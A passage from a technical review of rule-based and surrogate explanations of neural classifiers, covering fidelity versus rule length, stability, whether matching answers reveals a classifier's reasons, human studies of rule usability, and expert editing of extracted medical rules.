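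Short rules matched the network much more closely in the last layer, where it chooses its label. With a small penalty, the rules there agreed with the network on 98.7 per cent of handwritten digits, 98.8 per cent of clothing and 99.9 per cent of faces. In each case, the penalty lowered agreement by less than one percentage point. But this depends on how a network was trained. When the researchers trained the internal layers of a digit network to reconstruct its input and then added a last layer, they found no accurate rules for that layer at any length. Even the accurate rules describe labels in terms of internal units, which still need names.

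### What brevity costs in practice

*Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) describes the usual trade-off, in which surrogates that match a model more closely are often larger and harder to read. A designer can again set the balance with a penalty on length. Vidal and Ferry note that for some types of surrogate, such as decision trees and rule lists, existing optimisation programs can find the best compromise once the classifier's answers replace the true labels. The designer then knows that no shorter surrogate of that type matches the classifier as closely on the test points.

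Lal and Mithal show how expensive the last few points of fidelity can be. Their program converts a small network into rules that match it exactly, by dividing the possible inputs into regions where every unit behaves linearly. For a network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from nine features in census data, this takes 12,802 rules. Memorising every positive combination in the training data would take only 1,793. When the researchers kept only those rules that applied to at least one training example, 553 remained, and they still matched the network on 99.2 per cent of test cases. (The program considers the features in a fixed order, which splits some rules into several, so a shorter exact list may exist.)

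The shortened list still reproduced 98.2 per cent of the network's mistakes on the census data. On a set of nursery school applications, a list shortened from 280 rules to 242 had an overall fidelity of 98.5 per cent but reproduced only 53.1 per cent of the mistakes. To save space, a program discards the rules for rare cases, which may be the rules that explain the errors.

Longer rule sets aren't automatically more faithful, however. Hemker, Shams and Jamnik (2023), in *CGXplain*, compared their program with ECLAIRE, an earlier one that grows decision trees from a network's hidden layers. CGXplain charges a price for every rule and every term. It starts with a few candidate conditions and adds another only if the improvement is worth the price. It then looks at the hidden layers for rules that would correct the remaining errors, and keeps those that raise fidelity. All five data sets were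 tabular, and one of them was synthetic:

| Data | ECLAIRE: fidelity | ECLAIRE: terms | CGXplain: fidelity | CGXplain: terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telescope signals | 87.4% | 1,513 | 91.5% | 11.6 |
| Credit applications | 66.5% | 298 | 92.4% | 13.4 |
| Breast cancer, receptor status | 94.7% | 138 | 94.7% | 21.8 |
| Breast cancer, tissue type | 89.4% | 75 | 89.6% | 32.2 |
| Synthetic parity of two features | 91.4% | 263 | 92.4% | 10.4 |

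CGXplain's rules were much shorter than ECLAIRE's and at least as faithful on every data set. ECLAIRE's extra terms evidently came from its search method, since shorter rules described the networks just as well. Another program, RIPPER, was 0.4 points more faithful than CGXplain on the telescope data, at 91.9 per cent, but needed 463 terms.

The accuracy figures for medical rules left open whether training on the network's answers makes rules more faithful than training on true labels. In the same experiments, Hemker and colleagues ran their rule-finding method both ways, without using the hidden layers. Fidelity was higher with the network's answers on all five data sets, by 14.4 points on the synthetic data and by 0.6 to 4.7 points on the others.

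A more recent comparison gave a similar result on graph data, where the items to classify are linked to one another. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) reports a fidelity of 90.7 per cent with 77 rules on Cora, a collection of research papers linked by citations. An earlier program, LogicXGNN, reached 78.6 per cent with 318 rules. On PubMed, another citation collection, the newer method reached 99.9 per cent with 31 rules, and LogicXGNN reached 69.7 per cent with 153.

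Kodavanti and colleagues tested brevity more directly by running the same program with and without a reward for shorter rule sets. When accuracy was the only goal, the final rule sets for their medical tables had on average between 39 and 197 conditions. With the reward for brevity, the averages were between 1.5 and 13.9.

This reduction had little effect on accuracy. In 18 comparisons against the true labels, the short sets were more accurate than the longer ones in eight, less accurate in nine and equal in one. The largest gain was 2.3 percentage points and the largest loss 1.3. On patients outside the network's training range, the short sets were more accurate in four of nine comparisons. For one split of the heart disease data, accuracy on these patients rose from 82.9 to 84.8 per cent while the average number of conditions fell from 132 to 7. A plausible reason is that short rules are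 less likely to fit chance patterns in the training data. Results also varied less between runs with the short sets. Kodavanti and colleagues conclude that the short sets generally performed better, but their averages support only the weaker claim that shortening the rules did not consistently reduce accuracy and sometimes improved generalisation.

In one of these tests, on a split of the breast cancer data, the network classified every ordinary test case correctly, so a rule set's accuracy on those cases was the same as its fidelity to the network. The long rule sets, with about 39 conditions, and the short ones, with an average of 1.5, both agreed with the network on 94.7 per cent of cases, so the extra conditions did not increase fidelity.

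There is less evidence of this kind for photographs. Tredowicz and colleagues found that balanced fidelity on their twenty random classes rose only from 97.6 per cent with one condition to 98.4 per cent with up to six, though most of the rejected pictures in that test were easy. One visible part is often enough to tell a class from random pictures, but telling it from similar classes probably takes more conditions. A designer who chooses a rule's length using easy pictures may therefore make the rule too short.

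### Whether repeated runs give the same rule

If two runs of an explanation program on the same classifier produce different rules, a reader has reason to doubt both results. Hemker and colleagues call a method stable if it returns identical rules when only its random starting point changes. By this definition, CGXplain was stable and ECLAIRE was not. Hemker and colleagues attribute ECLAIRE's instability to the decision trees it uses in its intermediate steps.

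Ciravegna and colleagues used a looser measure, counting how often the same concepts appeared in a model's rules when they trained it several times, on different parts of the data or from different starting weights. On birds, the μ network scored 76.9 per cent, the ReLU network 44.2 and the decision tree 21.5. On democracies, the Bayesian rule list scored 73.3 per cent, the tree 72.0 and the μ network only 41.7. This measure ignores how a rule combines its concepts, so "wheels ∧ yellow panels" and "wheels ∨ yellow panels" would count as the same. It also reflects changes in the model itself, since two networks trained differently may decide differently, and then their rules should differ.

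For a frozen classifier, the test that Hemker and colleagues used is therefore more relevant, but when a rule passes it, other rules may be just as good. In the school bus example, "yellow panels" works as well as "wheels ∧ yellow panels". A stable program will return the same rule every time, which will be "yellow panels" if it penalizes length and the longer rule if it records every observed condition. An engineer can look for alternatives by removing one concept at a time, refitting the rule and checking whether fidelity falls.

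## Does matching the classifier's answers reveal its reasons?

The rules "yellow panels → school bus" and "wheels ∧ yellow panels → school bus" give the same answers on all 1,000 pictures in the school bus example. They differ on a house with yellow panels on its walls, which only the shorter rule labels a school bus. The 1,000 pictures include no such house, so they can't show which rule describes the classifier better. An engineer can test this by running the classifier on a picture of one. If the classifier doesn't label the house a school bus, the shorter rule is wrong, but the longer rule isn't necessarily right, because the classifier may be detecting a road under the panels instead of wheels.

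The same problem affects any model that learns from examples. Vidal and Ferry describe the Rashomon effect, in which many models predict about equally well while relying on different features. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies this to explanations, arguing that if several fit the same inputs and outputs equally well, the choice between them is based on something other than the evidence.

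In the simplest sense, a concept is one of a classifier's reasons if changing only that concept in a picture can change the label. Fidelity on ordinary pictures doesn't test this, because two such pictures rarely differ in only one concept. A stronger claim would be about the steps inside the classifier, and even agreement on every possible picture wouldn't establish it, because two networks could reach the same answers by different steps.

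### The wolf and the snow

The example of a classifier that recognises wolves by the snow comes from a real experiment. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin describe it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf, but no husky, had snow behind it. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

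Suppose an engineer extracts the rule "wolf-like ears ∧ wolf-like fur → wolf". On photographs like the original 20, it agrees with the classifier every time, and so does "snow → wolf". Swapping the backgrounds separates them:

| Picture | Classifier | "Snow" rule | "Ears and fur" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf on snow | wolf | wolf | wolf |
| Husky on grass | husky | husky | husky |
| Same wolf, edited onto grass | husky | husky | wolf |
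| Same husky, edited onto snow | wolf | wolf | husky |

The rule about ears and fur is right about all four animals, but it misdescribes how the classifier decides. However, replacing snow with grass also darkens the bottom of the picture, so the classifier may be responding to brightness rather than to the snow itself. An engineer could test this by moving the husky onto pale sand.

### Rudin's argument

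Rudin (2018) makes the best-known objection to surrogates in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, arguing that such explanations "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the model on every input, it would be equal to the model, and nobody would need the original. So if the original has no simple equivalent, any simpler model must differ from it somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong in the other 10 per cent of cases, and users usually don't know which cases those are.

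This argument holds when both models take the same inputs. Exact rules exist for some small networks, such as the parity network that DeepRED reproduced, but those rules could then replace the network. Rules over concepts are a partial exception, because even a perfect rule can't replace the classifier if detectors compute the concepts from the classifier's activations. Such a rule can be both short and exact, but only because the detectors contain the complexity it leaves out.

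Rudin's second argument applies even when the answers match. COMPAS is a proprietary system that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its predictions, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. But race correlates with age and criminal history, and COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. A linear surrogate may use race to make up for effects of age and criminal history that a straight line can't fit. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS doesn't use race beyond these correlations, and suggests calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. The term also suits logic rules that approximate an image classifier but have been tested only on ordinary pictures.

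### What an approximation can be used for

Defenders of surrogates argue that they can be useful despite being inexact. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, compares them to the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which treats gas molecules as if they did not interact. The law is still accurate enough in many conditions, and physicists know its limits. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, likewise points out that scientists have never required their models to be strictly true. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) adds the condition that users must stay aware of where an explanation departs from the model it explains.

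This reply works for a rule that leaves out minor details, but not for the rule about ears and fur, which leaves out the only feature that affects the classifier's decisions. Fleisher's own account requires a surrogate to pick out features that make a difference to the original model's behaviour, and only an experiment can show whether it does. The comparison with the gas law also assumes that we know where the rule holds, but a fidelity score measures agreement only on the kind of picture used in the test.

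Within those limits, a rule can predict the classifier's label on similar pictures, summarise how it treats a class, and point to a possible fault. For example, even if "snow ∧ tree ↔ wolf" is only approximate, it gives an engineer a reason to test the classifier on a photo of a wolf on grass.

A concept's absence from a rule doesn't prove that the classifier ignores it, and the rule isn't guaranteed to hold for unusual pictures. A rule also can't supply the reasons people are owed when a decision harms them. Fleisher gives the example of a loan applicant who is told that their income was too low. If something else drove the decision, the lender has failed to respect the applicant's right to an explanation, however often the surrogate matches the lender's model.

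Rules about a classifier also don't establish facts about the world. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) distinguish checking a model's predictions against what happens from checking an explanation against the model. Neither check shows that the model reaches its predictions in the way the world produces the outcomes, and making both stricter doesn't help. An explanation can still suggest a hypothesis, which scientists then have to test with other evidence.

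Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested several of these purposes on models that predict how stroke patients will fare. They planted one flaw, such as a reversed risk factor, in each of 24 models and mixed these with eight clean ones. The language model GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times, seeing only its predictions. Its surrogates accounted for an average of 97.6 per cent of the variance in the models' outputs, and it found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits. However, of the 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60 per cent failed, mostly because the effects were real but too small to count. The audits were least useful for discovering relationships in patients. Of the 601 unexpected relationships that GPT-6 Astra reported from the clean models, 11 per cent held in later patients, compared with 6 per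 cent of random pairs.

### A close match can miss what made the network good

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, measured how much a surrogate can lose despite a close match. The study used networks that predict numbers from tables, with linear formulas as surrogates. Its linearity score compares a network N with the linear surrogate S that imitates it best:

λ = 1 − average of (N − S)² / variance of N.

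A score of 1 means the linear formula reproduces the network exactly, and 0 means it does no better than always predicting the network's average output. Eshbaugh first checked the score on an artificial curve, x·sin(x) with some noise. The network learned the curve well, but no straight line could fit it, so the score was about zero, as expected.

On medical insurance costs, the surrogate matched the network with a score of 0.92. The network explained 87 per cent of the variance in the true costs, a linear model trained directly on those costs explained 78 per cent, and the surrogate explained only 67 per cent. The network's advantage over the directly trained linear model came from curved relationships and interactions that a linear formula can't express, so a linear surrogate couldn't reproduce it. That advantage was only nine percentage points, so the surrogate could lose all of it and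 still match the network closely.

The further drop from 78 to 67 per cent is harder to explain. If both linear models were exact least-squares fits to the data used for scoring, a linear correction could remove about 85 per cent of the network's squared error. That would be surprising for a well-trained network, so the choice of data or the training of the surrogate may have made the drop larger.

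In the last test, Eshbaugh trained the network and its surrogate on California house prices from districts in the middle 80 per cent of incomes. The linearity score was about 0.65 in both this middle range and the richest tenth, but the surrogate's typical error was 0.199 larger than the network's in the middle range and 0.086 smaller in the richest tenth, in the units of the data. In the poorest tenth, the linearity score fell to 0.29.

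None of this is a fault if the aim is only to describe the network. But it shows that a surrogate can reproduce most of a network's behaviour and still miss the part that justified using a network, which in an image classifier may be the ability to tell similar classes apart.

### Testing on harder and edited pictures

Pictures of similar classes, known as hard negatives, can expose a rule that uses the wrong evidence. In tests by Tredowicz and colleagues, the "wheels" region appeared in 78 per cent of the pictures of other road vehicles that the classifier did not label as school buses, but in under 1 per cent of random rejected pictures. "Wheels" therefore seems an excellent reason for the label when the comparison is with random pictures. The second network's balanced fidelity was about 99 per cent for both beagles and school buses in the ordinary test, but fell to 67 per cent for beagles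 and 85 per cent for school buses when the rejected pictures came from the five most similar classes.

Another test is whether the rules still match the classifier on unfamiliar data. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) simplified the internal representations of networks that match brackets or complete computer code. The simplified versions were consistently more faithful to the originals on familiar data than on systematically different data. Sometimes they handled the new data better than the original network did, which is also a failure of imitation. An engineer could make the same comparison between an image classifier and its rules, using drawings, night photographs or photographs taken from unusual angles.

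Edited pictures test reasons most directly. The engineer changes one concept and records whether the classifier and the rule change their answers. Two figures matter: how often the rule changes when the classifier does, and how often it stays the same when the classifier does. A rule that reacted to every edit would score perfectly on the first and fail the second. In the wolf example, the rule about ears and fur follows neither of the two changes. (When Tredowicz and colleagues deleted regions from pictures, their second network followed only 2 to 4 per cent of the classifier's changes of decision.)

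The edit itself can also cause a poor result in a deletion test. A grey square over the wheels, for instance, hides them and adds a new shape to the picture. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, consider deletion tests unreliable because it is unclear how to remove one concept without affecting others, and because the edited picture may be unlike any real one, so the classifier's answer may mean little.

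Another danger arises when a program searches for edits that change the label, because standard methods tend to find pixel changes that people can't see (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025, *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*). Such an edit changes the label without changing any concept. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) therefore requires the edited picture to be realistic and the new label to stay the same under small variations of that picture. These conditions are hard to check directly, so the paper uses substitutes, including whether the edit also changes a retrained model's answer. Even a realistic edit doesn't help if the concept has the wrong name. If a "wheels" score actually responds to roads, removing the wheels doesn't test it.

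### Intervening inside the network

Researchers can also change a network's internal activations instead of the picture. Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, include such an intervention in their definition of a faithful surrogate. They studied networks that take a table of labelled rows and predict the labels of new rows without further training. A simple rule counts as faithful if it meets four criteria:

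1. Its predicted probabilities have a correlation of at least 0.85 with the network's.
2. Its accuracy is within three percentage points of the network's.
3. Its labels agree with the network's on new data, with a score of at least 0.8 after a correction for chance agreement.
4. It survives an intervention that preserves only the parts of the network named in the rule.

For TabPFNv2, the rule is a weighted vote. Each labelled row votes for its own label, weighted by the attention it receives in layer 9, which is how strongly that layer draws on the row. Making all the weights equal reduced accuracy from 87 to 49 per cent, no better than always choosing the most common class. For TabICLv2, the rule averages the internal descriptions of each class and picks the class with the nearest average. The TabPFNv2 rule met all four criteria on 40 of 49 datasets, and the TabICLv2 rule did so on 43. A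 third network, Mitra, also seemed to use a weighted vote, but the rule missed the accuracy criterion by 1.5 points.

TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 are almost equally accurate, at 85.4 and 86.4 per cent, but exchanging their rules lowered accuracy by 33 points in one direction and 40 in the other. The accuracy figures alone give no reason to suspect that the networks work so differently. Even so, Biloš and colleagues present their rules as simple descriptions of behaviour that experiments can refute, and don't claim that they describe the internal computation. The rules correctly predicted how to make each network fail.

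*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) describes a test on ResNet18, a convolutional network that labelled a photograph "driveway" with 69 per cent confidence. The researchers removed one concept from the network's activations for some patches of the photograph and added another. In one trial the label changed to an apartment building, with 22 per cent confidence, and in another to a runway, with 57 per cent. An engineer could use the same technique to check whether removing "wheels" changes the label "school bus". However, the example covers only one photograph, and altered activations can be as unrealistic as altered pixels.

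A concept may matter even if removing it from an image doesn't change the classifier's answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that networks often contain several routes to the same answer, each sufficient alone. For example, a bus might satisfy both alternatives in the invented rule "(wheels ∧ yellow panels) ∨ (roof sign ∧ window row ∧ ¬red paint) → school bus". Removing either the wheels or the roof sign leaves the label unchanged, but removing both changes it, which shows that they matter.

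### Training on changes of decision

The second network can also train on edited examples to learn how the original reacts to changes. Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) did this with restaurant reviews in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*. Crowd workers rewrote 2,299 original reviews to change one of four concepts: food, service, noise or ambiance. The data set has 15,089 texts, including the originals. The original classifier, g, predicts a review's star rating.

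Suppose x is a review that praises the service and x′ is the same review rewritten to criticise it. The second network, f, trains on a weighted sum of two losses:

CE(g(x), f(x)) + CE(g(x′), f(x, "service: negative")),

where CE is cross-entropy. The first term is ordinary imitation. In the second, f reads the original review with a marker for the change and must give the answer that g gives to the rewritten one. Another version of the method reserves some of f's internal units for each concept. To simulate bad service, a program copies the "service" units from another review that complains about it.

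The researchers scored each method by the distance between the change it predicted in the classifier's output and the actual change, so lower is better. For a classifier built on the language model BERT, the best earlier method scored 0.74, and both versions of the new method scored 0.45. Because rewritten reviews are expensive, the researchers also tried pairing existing reviews that differed in one labelled concept. With these pairs, the version with the marker scored 0.63.

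S-Learner, one of the methods they compared, resembles the second networks described here because it predicts the four concepts and uses only those to imitate the classifier. It scored 0.74 without the rewritten reviews and 0.73 when the researchers simply added them to its training data. Wu and colleagues conclude that their own network did better because it was explicitly trained on changes. That is probably part of the reason, but their network also had the advantages of using the whole review and starting as a copy of the classifier. Although it predicts changes better, it is a full language model, so it is no easier to interpret than the classifier.

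A second network that works on concept scores doesn't need a marker, because the edit already appears in its input. When an engineer replaces the snow behind a wolf, the snow score drops from 1 to 0. The engineer can add the edited pictures to the training data along with a penalty for each pair:

| [g(x′) − g(x)] − [f(c′) − f(c)] |,

where c and c′ are the concept scores before and after the edit. If the classifier's "wolf" score falls from 1 to 0 while a network that uses only ears and fur stays at 1, the penalty is 1. A network that uses snow pays nothing. The edited pictures also fill in missing rows of the truth table, so the extracted rule no longer has to guess about wolves on grass.

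Getting the pairs is difficult because, as *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) explains, two images rarely differ in just one concept. A handwritten 2 and a handwritten 3 also differ in style and stroke width, which text leaves out. The researchers therefore approximate such pairs by matching existing images. They take equal numbers of images with and without the change and find the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total distance between the network's internal descriptions. This assumes that images with similar descriptions are also alike in their other concepts.

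Matching photographs can't help with the original wolf pictures, however, because every wolf there has snow behind it. The only possible match without snow is a picture of a husky, which differs in both the animal and the background. To find out which the classifier uses, an engineer needs a new or edited picture of a wolf without snow.

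## Can people follow the rules and act on them?

Rule length, the usual proxy for readability, doesn't measure whether people can apply a rule or whether applying it helps them. "Wheels ∧ yellow panels → school bus" has only two literals, but anyone applying it to a photograph has to decide whether a thin yellow stripe counts as a panel. Even someone who applies the rule perfectly may be no better at the task they wanted it for, such as spotting the classifier's mistakes.

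### Predicting a classifier from its scorecard

Tredowicz and colleagues tested whether people could apply their *AtomEx* scorecards. Thirty volunteers filled in an anonymous online form about three classifiers, which detected prairie chickens, beagles and school buses. The form never named these categories. For each classifier, participants studied six solved examples and the scorecard, which awards points for coloured regions that fill enough of the picture. They then predicted the classifier's yes-or-no answer for eight new photographs. They had no time limit and could go back to the scorecard. The test pages apparently showed plain photographs, so participants had to find the regions themselves.

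The classifiers accepted half of the 24 photographs, so guessing would give 50 per cent agreement. A person who applied the scorecards perfectly would reach 87.5 per cent, because each scorecard was wrong about one photograph. Participants agreed with the classifiers on 60.4 per cent on average, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 56.1 to 64.7. The result depended heavily on the type of photograph:

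| Photographs | Number | Scorecard | Classifier | Participants who said yes | Agreement with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target class | 9 | yes | yes | 79.3% | 79.3% |
| Look-alike that both accept | 3 | yes | yes | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| Look-alike that only the scorecard accepts | 3 | yes | no | 70.0% | 30.0% |
| Look-alike that both reject | 6 | no | no | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| Other object of the same kind | 3 | no | no | 54.4% | 45.6% |

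When the scorecard mispredicted the classifier's decision, participants mostly gave the scorecard's answer. Tredowicz and colleagues conclude that participants were following the scorecard. That is plausible, since they said yes more often to every type of photograph that the scorecard accepts than to those it rejects. But a look-alike that the scorecard wrongly accepts probably also resembles the solved examples in ways that people notice without counting points. The study had no group that saw only the examples, so it can't show how much the scorecard influenced participants' answers.

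Most of the shortfall came from participants' mistakes in applying the scorecard, not from its three errors. Someone who applied it perfectly would still get those three photographs wrong and lose 12.5 percentage points, but participants scored another 27 points below that. Based on the figures in the table, they gave the scorecard's answer on only about 65 per cent of the photographs.

Simple arithmetic didn't obviously help. On the prairie chicken scorecard, any one of three regions earns enough points alone. The beagle scorecard requires its five-point region plus one other, or three of the two-point regions. Yet agreement was 65.0 per cent for beagles, 59.6 per cent for school buses and 56.7 per cent for prairie chickens, which was not clearly above chance. (The differences between the three were not statistically significant, and everyone saw the prairie chickens first.)

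Judging the regions is probably the harder part. On a beagle scorecard with the same points, the muzzle and face count only if they fill at least 4.82 per cent of the picture, and in one example they fill 4.21 per cent, a difference too small to see. Participants rated their confidence at 2.67 out of 5 on average, and the confident ones did no better than the rest, so a user may not know whether they have understood the rule.

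### What slows readers down

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) gave people all the facts in words, so they didn't have to judge pictures. The researchers invented rules about which foods or medicines suit various aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. With the rules in front of them, participants predicted a recommendation, checked a suggested one, or decided whether changing one fact would change the answer.

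The researchers recruited 900 people online, 150 for each of six experiments, and kept 367, mostly by excluding those who failed the practice questions. The results therefore describe people who could already read such rules. (*Editable XAI* (2026), which tested rules that people can edit, also prepared its participants with a tutorial and screening questions.)

Lage and colleagues varied the rules and measured how long people took to reach a correct answer:

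| Change to the rules | Extra time, recipes | Extra time, medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 s | 1.2 s |
| One more term in each line's output | 1.6 s | 2.4 s |
| One more intermediate concept | 5.9 s | 6.0 s |
| Writing such concepts out in place instead of naming them separately | −7.9 s | −13.0 s |
| One more repetition of the input conditions | 0.9 s | 1.9 s |

An intermediate concept here is a combination of conditions that can recur in several rules. One more of them cost as much time as five or six extra lines. Repetition had no statistically significant effect. (Lage and colleagues write that length had a significant effect only for recipes, but the p-values in their table are smaller for medicines.)

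In this experiment, people were unexpectedly faster when each line gave the full condition instead of a name defined elsewhere. A designer might, for example, define "bus body" as "yellow panels ∧ window row", hoping to make later rules easier to read. People may have been slower with names because they had to look up the definitions. The numbered exceptions in NeSyFOLD's rules require the same kind of lookup. The experiment didn't test names that readers already know, which might work better.

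None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Participants had instructions to put accuracy before speed, so harder rules slowed them down instead. But people made more mistakes, and took 9 to 21 seconds longer, when deciding whether a change would alter the answer than when predicting a recommendation. Unfortunately, engineers ask this harder type of question when they look for the reasons behind a classifier's decision, for example whether it would still label an image "school bus" without the wheels.

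An older survey suggests that compact rules save time when people use rules learned from real data. *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017) describes a method that allows several values in one condition, as in "the panels are yellow or orange". The researchers sent a survey to 70 undergraduates, who used rules about credit card data to make predictions. They needed less than half as much time with the compact rules as with rules from two older programs, CBA and RIPPER. Their accuracy was also among the highest with the compact rules, and was lowest with a Bayesian rule list. The rules from these methods differ in more than length, so the survey can't isolate the effect of length.

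People who can state a rule can't always use it. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) tested people on an AI system that classifies time series (measurements taken in sequence). When the explanations were fully correct, 14 participants could describe the system's rule, and 12 of them predicted its answers with at least 80 per cent accuracy. When the explanations were 85 per cent correct, 17 could describe the rule, but only 8 predicted that well. The scoring was generous, since a brief mention of "peaks" could count as a correct description. Even so, an interview that only asked users to describe the rule would have missed the harm the incorrect explanations did to their predictions.

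### Rules that match closely and mislead

In a test of clinical decision support, *Fool Me Once?* (2024) found that participants spent about as long on cases with incorrect explanations as on those with correct ones. Average decision time rose from 36.0 seconds without an explanation to 43.1 seconds with a combination of explanation types.

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) studied a more dangerous case, in which the rules match the classifier almost perfectly but leave out what people would object to. They used records of about 32,000 defendants whom US courts had released on bail. First they asked 47 law students which of 37 features a classifier should use to predict who would flee or commit another crime. The students most wanted to exclude race and gender and to include earlier jail terms and failures to appear in court.

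The researchers then built a classifier that did the opposite. It used race and gender and ignored the two features that the students wanted. The classifier was itself a set of if-then rules, so people could judge it directly. The researchers also produced three explanations of it, controlling which features each could mention. Each of 41 students saw either the classifier or one explanation, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it:

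| What the students saw | Fidelity | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail terms and missed court dates | Students who would deploy it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | 100% | yes | no | 9.1% |
| First explanation | 97.3% | no | no | 70% |
| Second explanation | 98.9% | yes | yes | 10% |
| Third explanation | 98.2% | no | yes | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, but the gap is too wide to be plausibly due to chance. The students had also read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but most of those who saw no mention of race or gender still trusted the model.

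Such explanations are possible because other features can stand in for the missing ones, as a postcode can for race. Lakkaraju and Bastani hid the features on purpose, but a designer of image rules could do so by accident, for instance by leaving "snow" off the list of concepts. A biologist who reads "wolf-like ears ∧ wolf-like fur → wolf" would then probably approve of the classifier, even though it relies on the background.

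Six more students could explore several explanations, for instance by asking how the classifier treats defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the classifier. Six people are too few to support a firm conclusion, and exploring explanations helps only if users know what to ask about.

### Letting a doctor edit the rules

An expert who understands a rule may also want to change it. Ngan, Phelan and colleagues tried this on chest X-rays in *Closing the Neural-Symbolic Cycle*. They trained a convolutional network on 400 images to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, and set aside 80 images for validation. The network was 96.2 per cent accurate. They then used ERIC to extract rules from the filters in the network's last convolutional layer. The rules were 94.5 per cent accurate, with a fidelity of 98.2 per cent.

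The rules used five filters. To give them names, the researchers trained another network to locate nine parts of the chest and matched the filters to these parts. One filter corresponded to the upper middle of the chest, one to the outline of the heart and two to the right collarbone. The fifth had no clear meaning. An experienced medical professional kept the first two, discarded the other three and added filters for the left and right hilum, where the airways and blood vessels enter each lung. A program then built a new decision tree from the four chosen filters. One of its rules was

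¬upper middle chest ∧ left hilum ∧ ¬right hilum → effusion.

Here "¬right hilum" means that the filter is inactive, not that the patient lacks a right hilum.

The edited rules were 94.8 per cent accurate. Finally, the researchers trained a new network to imitate the rules, and a version almost 90 per cent smaller than the original reached 93.8 per cent. With 80 validation images, each image accounts for 1.25 percentage points, so the differences in accuracy between the two sets of rules and the small network mean very little.

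Editing changes what the rules describe. The first set approximated the original network and showed that two collarbone filters helped to predict its answers, which a hospital would want to know before using the network. The edited set, which leaves those filters out, is a new classifier that the expert finds more sensible, and the first set's fidelity of 98.2 per cent doesn't apply to it.

The choice of relevant regions is also open to question. The researchers class the collarbones and the costophrenic angles (the lower outer corners of the lungs) as less relevant, and the original network's accuracy fell to 54.8 per cent when they kept only the filters for these regions. But Ngan, Garcez and Townsend (2022) note in *Extracting Meaningful High-Fidelity Knowledge from Convolutional Neural Networks* that pleural effusion often blunts the costophrenic angles.

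The 2022 paper describes another way to name the filters. For each filter, a program combines the activation maps of the ten images that activate it most strongly. The combined map shows where the filter usually responds. This works only because frontal X-rays line up with one another. The program then groups similar maps, and the researchers match each group to a region of the chest. For pleural effusion, 66 per cent of the maps fell into a group that matched no clear region.

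A region alone doesn't reveal what a filter detects there, so the researchers also compare the images with the highest and lowest activations. On portraits, for example, one filter distinguished angular jaws from round ones. On X-rays, the comparison exposed a possible shortcut in a network that detects COVID-19. One of its rules was

¬MC ∧ NY ∧ ¬ET → COVID-19,

where NY and ET concern haziness in the lungs, but MC responds to how grey the whole image is. The COVID-19 images and the healthy ones came from different collections, so greyness could give away the answer without any sign of disease.

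Ngan, Garcez and Townsend conclude that the network wrongly used greyness. Their other tests leave some doubt about how much greyness mattered. MC belonged to the group of filters with no clear region, and switching off that whole group hardly changed the accuracy of the COVID-19 networks. Perhaps other filters carried the same information, or the networks didn't need it.

Only one medical user took part, and only in the editing step. The researchers found the greyness shortcut themselves and left closer work with clinicians for later. Both papers propose using the rules to audit medical networks, but neither tested whether the rules help doctors diagnose patients or catch a network's mistakes.

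### Using rules to reject altered pictures

A program can also act on the rules without anyone reading them. Ciravegna and colleagues tested whether extracted rules could help detect adversarial examples, in this case pictures that someone has altered slightly to make a network give the wrong answer. The change can be too small for a person to notice.

Researchers trained a network to predict a bird's species and its visible attributes. They then altered photographs with an attack aimed at the species predictions, and a program used rules extracted from their explainers to check whether the predicted species and attributes were consistent. For example, if the rule for the black-footed albatross requires a hooked seabird's bill, the program can reject a picture that the network labels as that albatross without detecting such a bill.

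With this check, the network's accuracy under attack increased considerably, although the paper shows the increase only in a chart. The ReLU network's rules gave better protection than the μ network's but took more computation. They were also about four times as long on the bird images, which makes them harder for people to read even though they were more useful against attacks.

This was a brief experiment with no human users, and it didn't test the rules as explanations of the attacked network, because the explainers had learned from true labels. The attack also targeted only the species predictions. An attacker who knew about the check could try to alter the attribute predictions too, so that the picture satisfies the rule for the wrong bird.

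## How does this compare with other explanations of a trained classifier?

A second network with logic rules needs only the classifier's answers and a score for each concept. It is trained once, and its rule then applies to any number of pictures, but the rule may not match the classifier on pictures unlike those in the test. Among other post-hoc methods, a heat map takes a fraction of a second to produce but contains no rule. A formal explanation comes with a proof, but this method has so far worked only on small networks.

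### Heat maps and predicted masks

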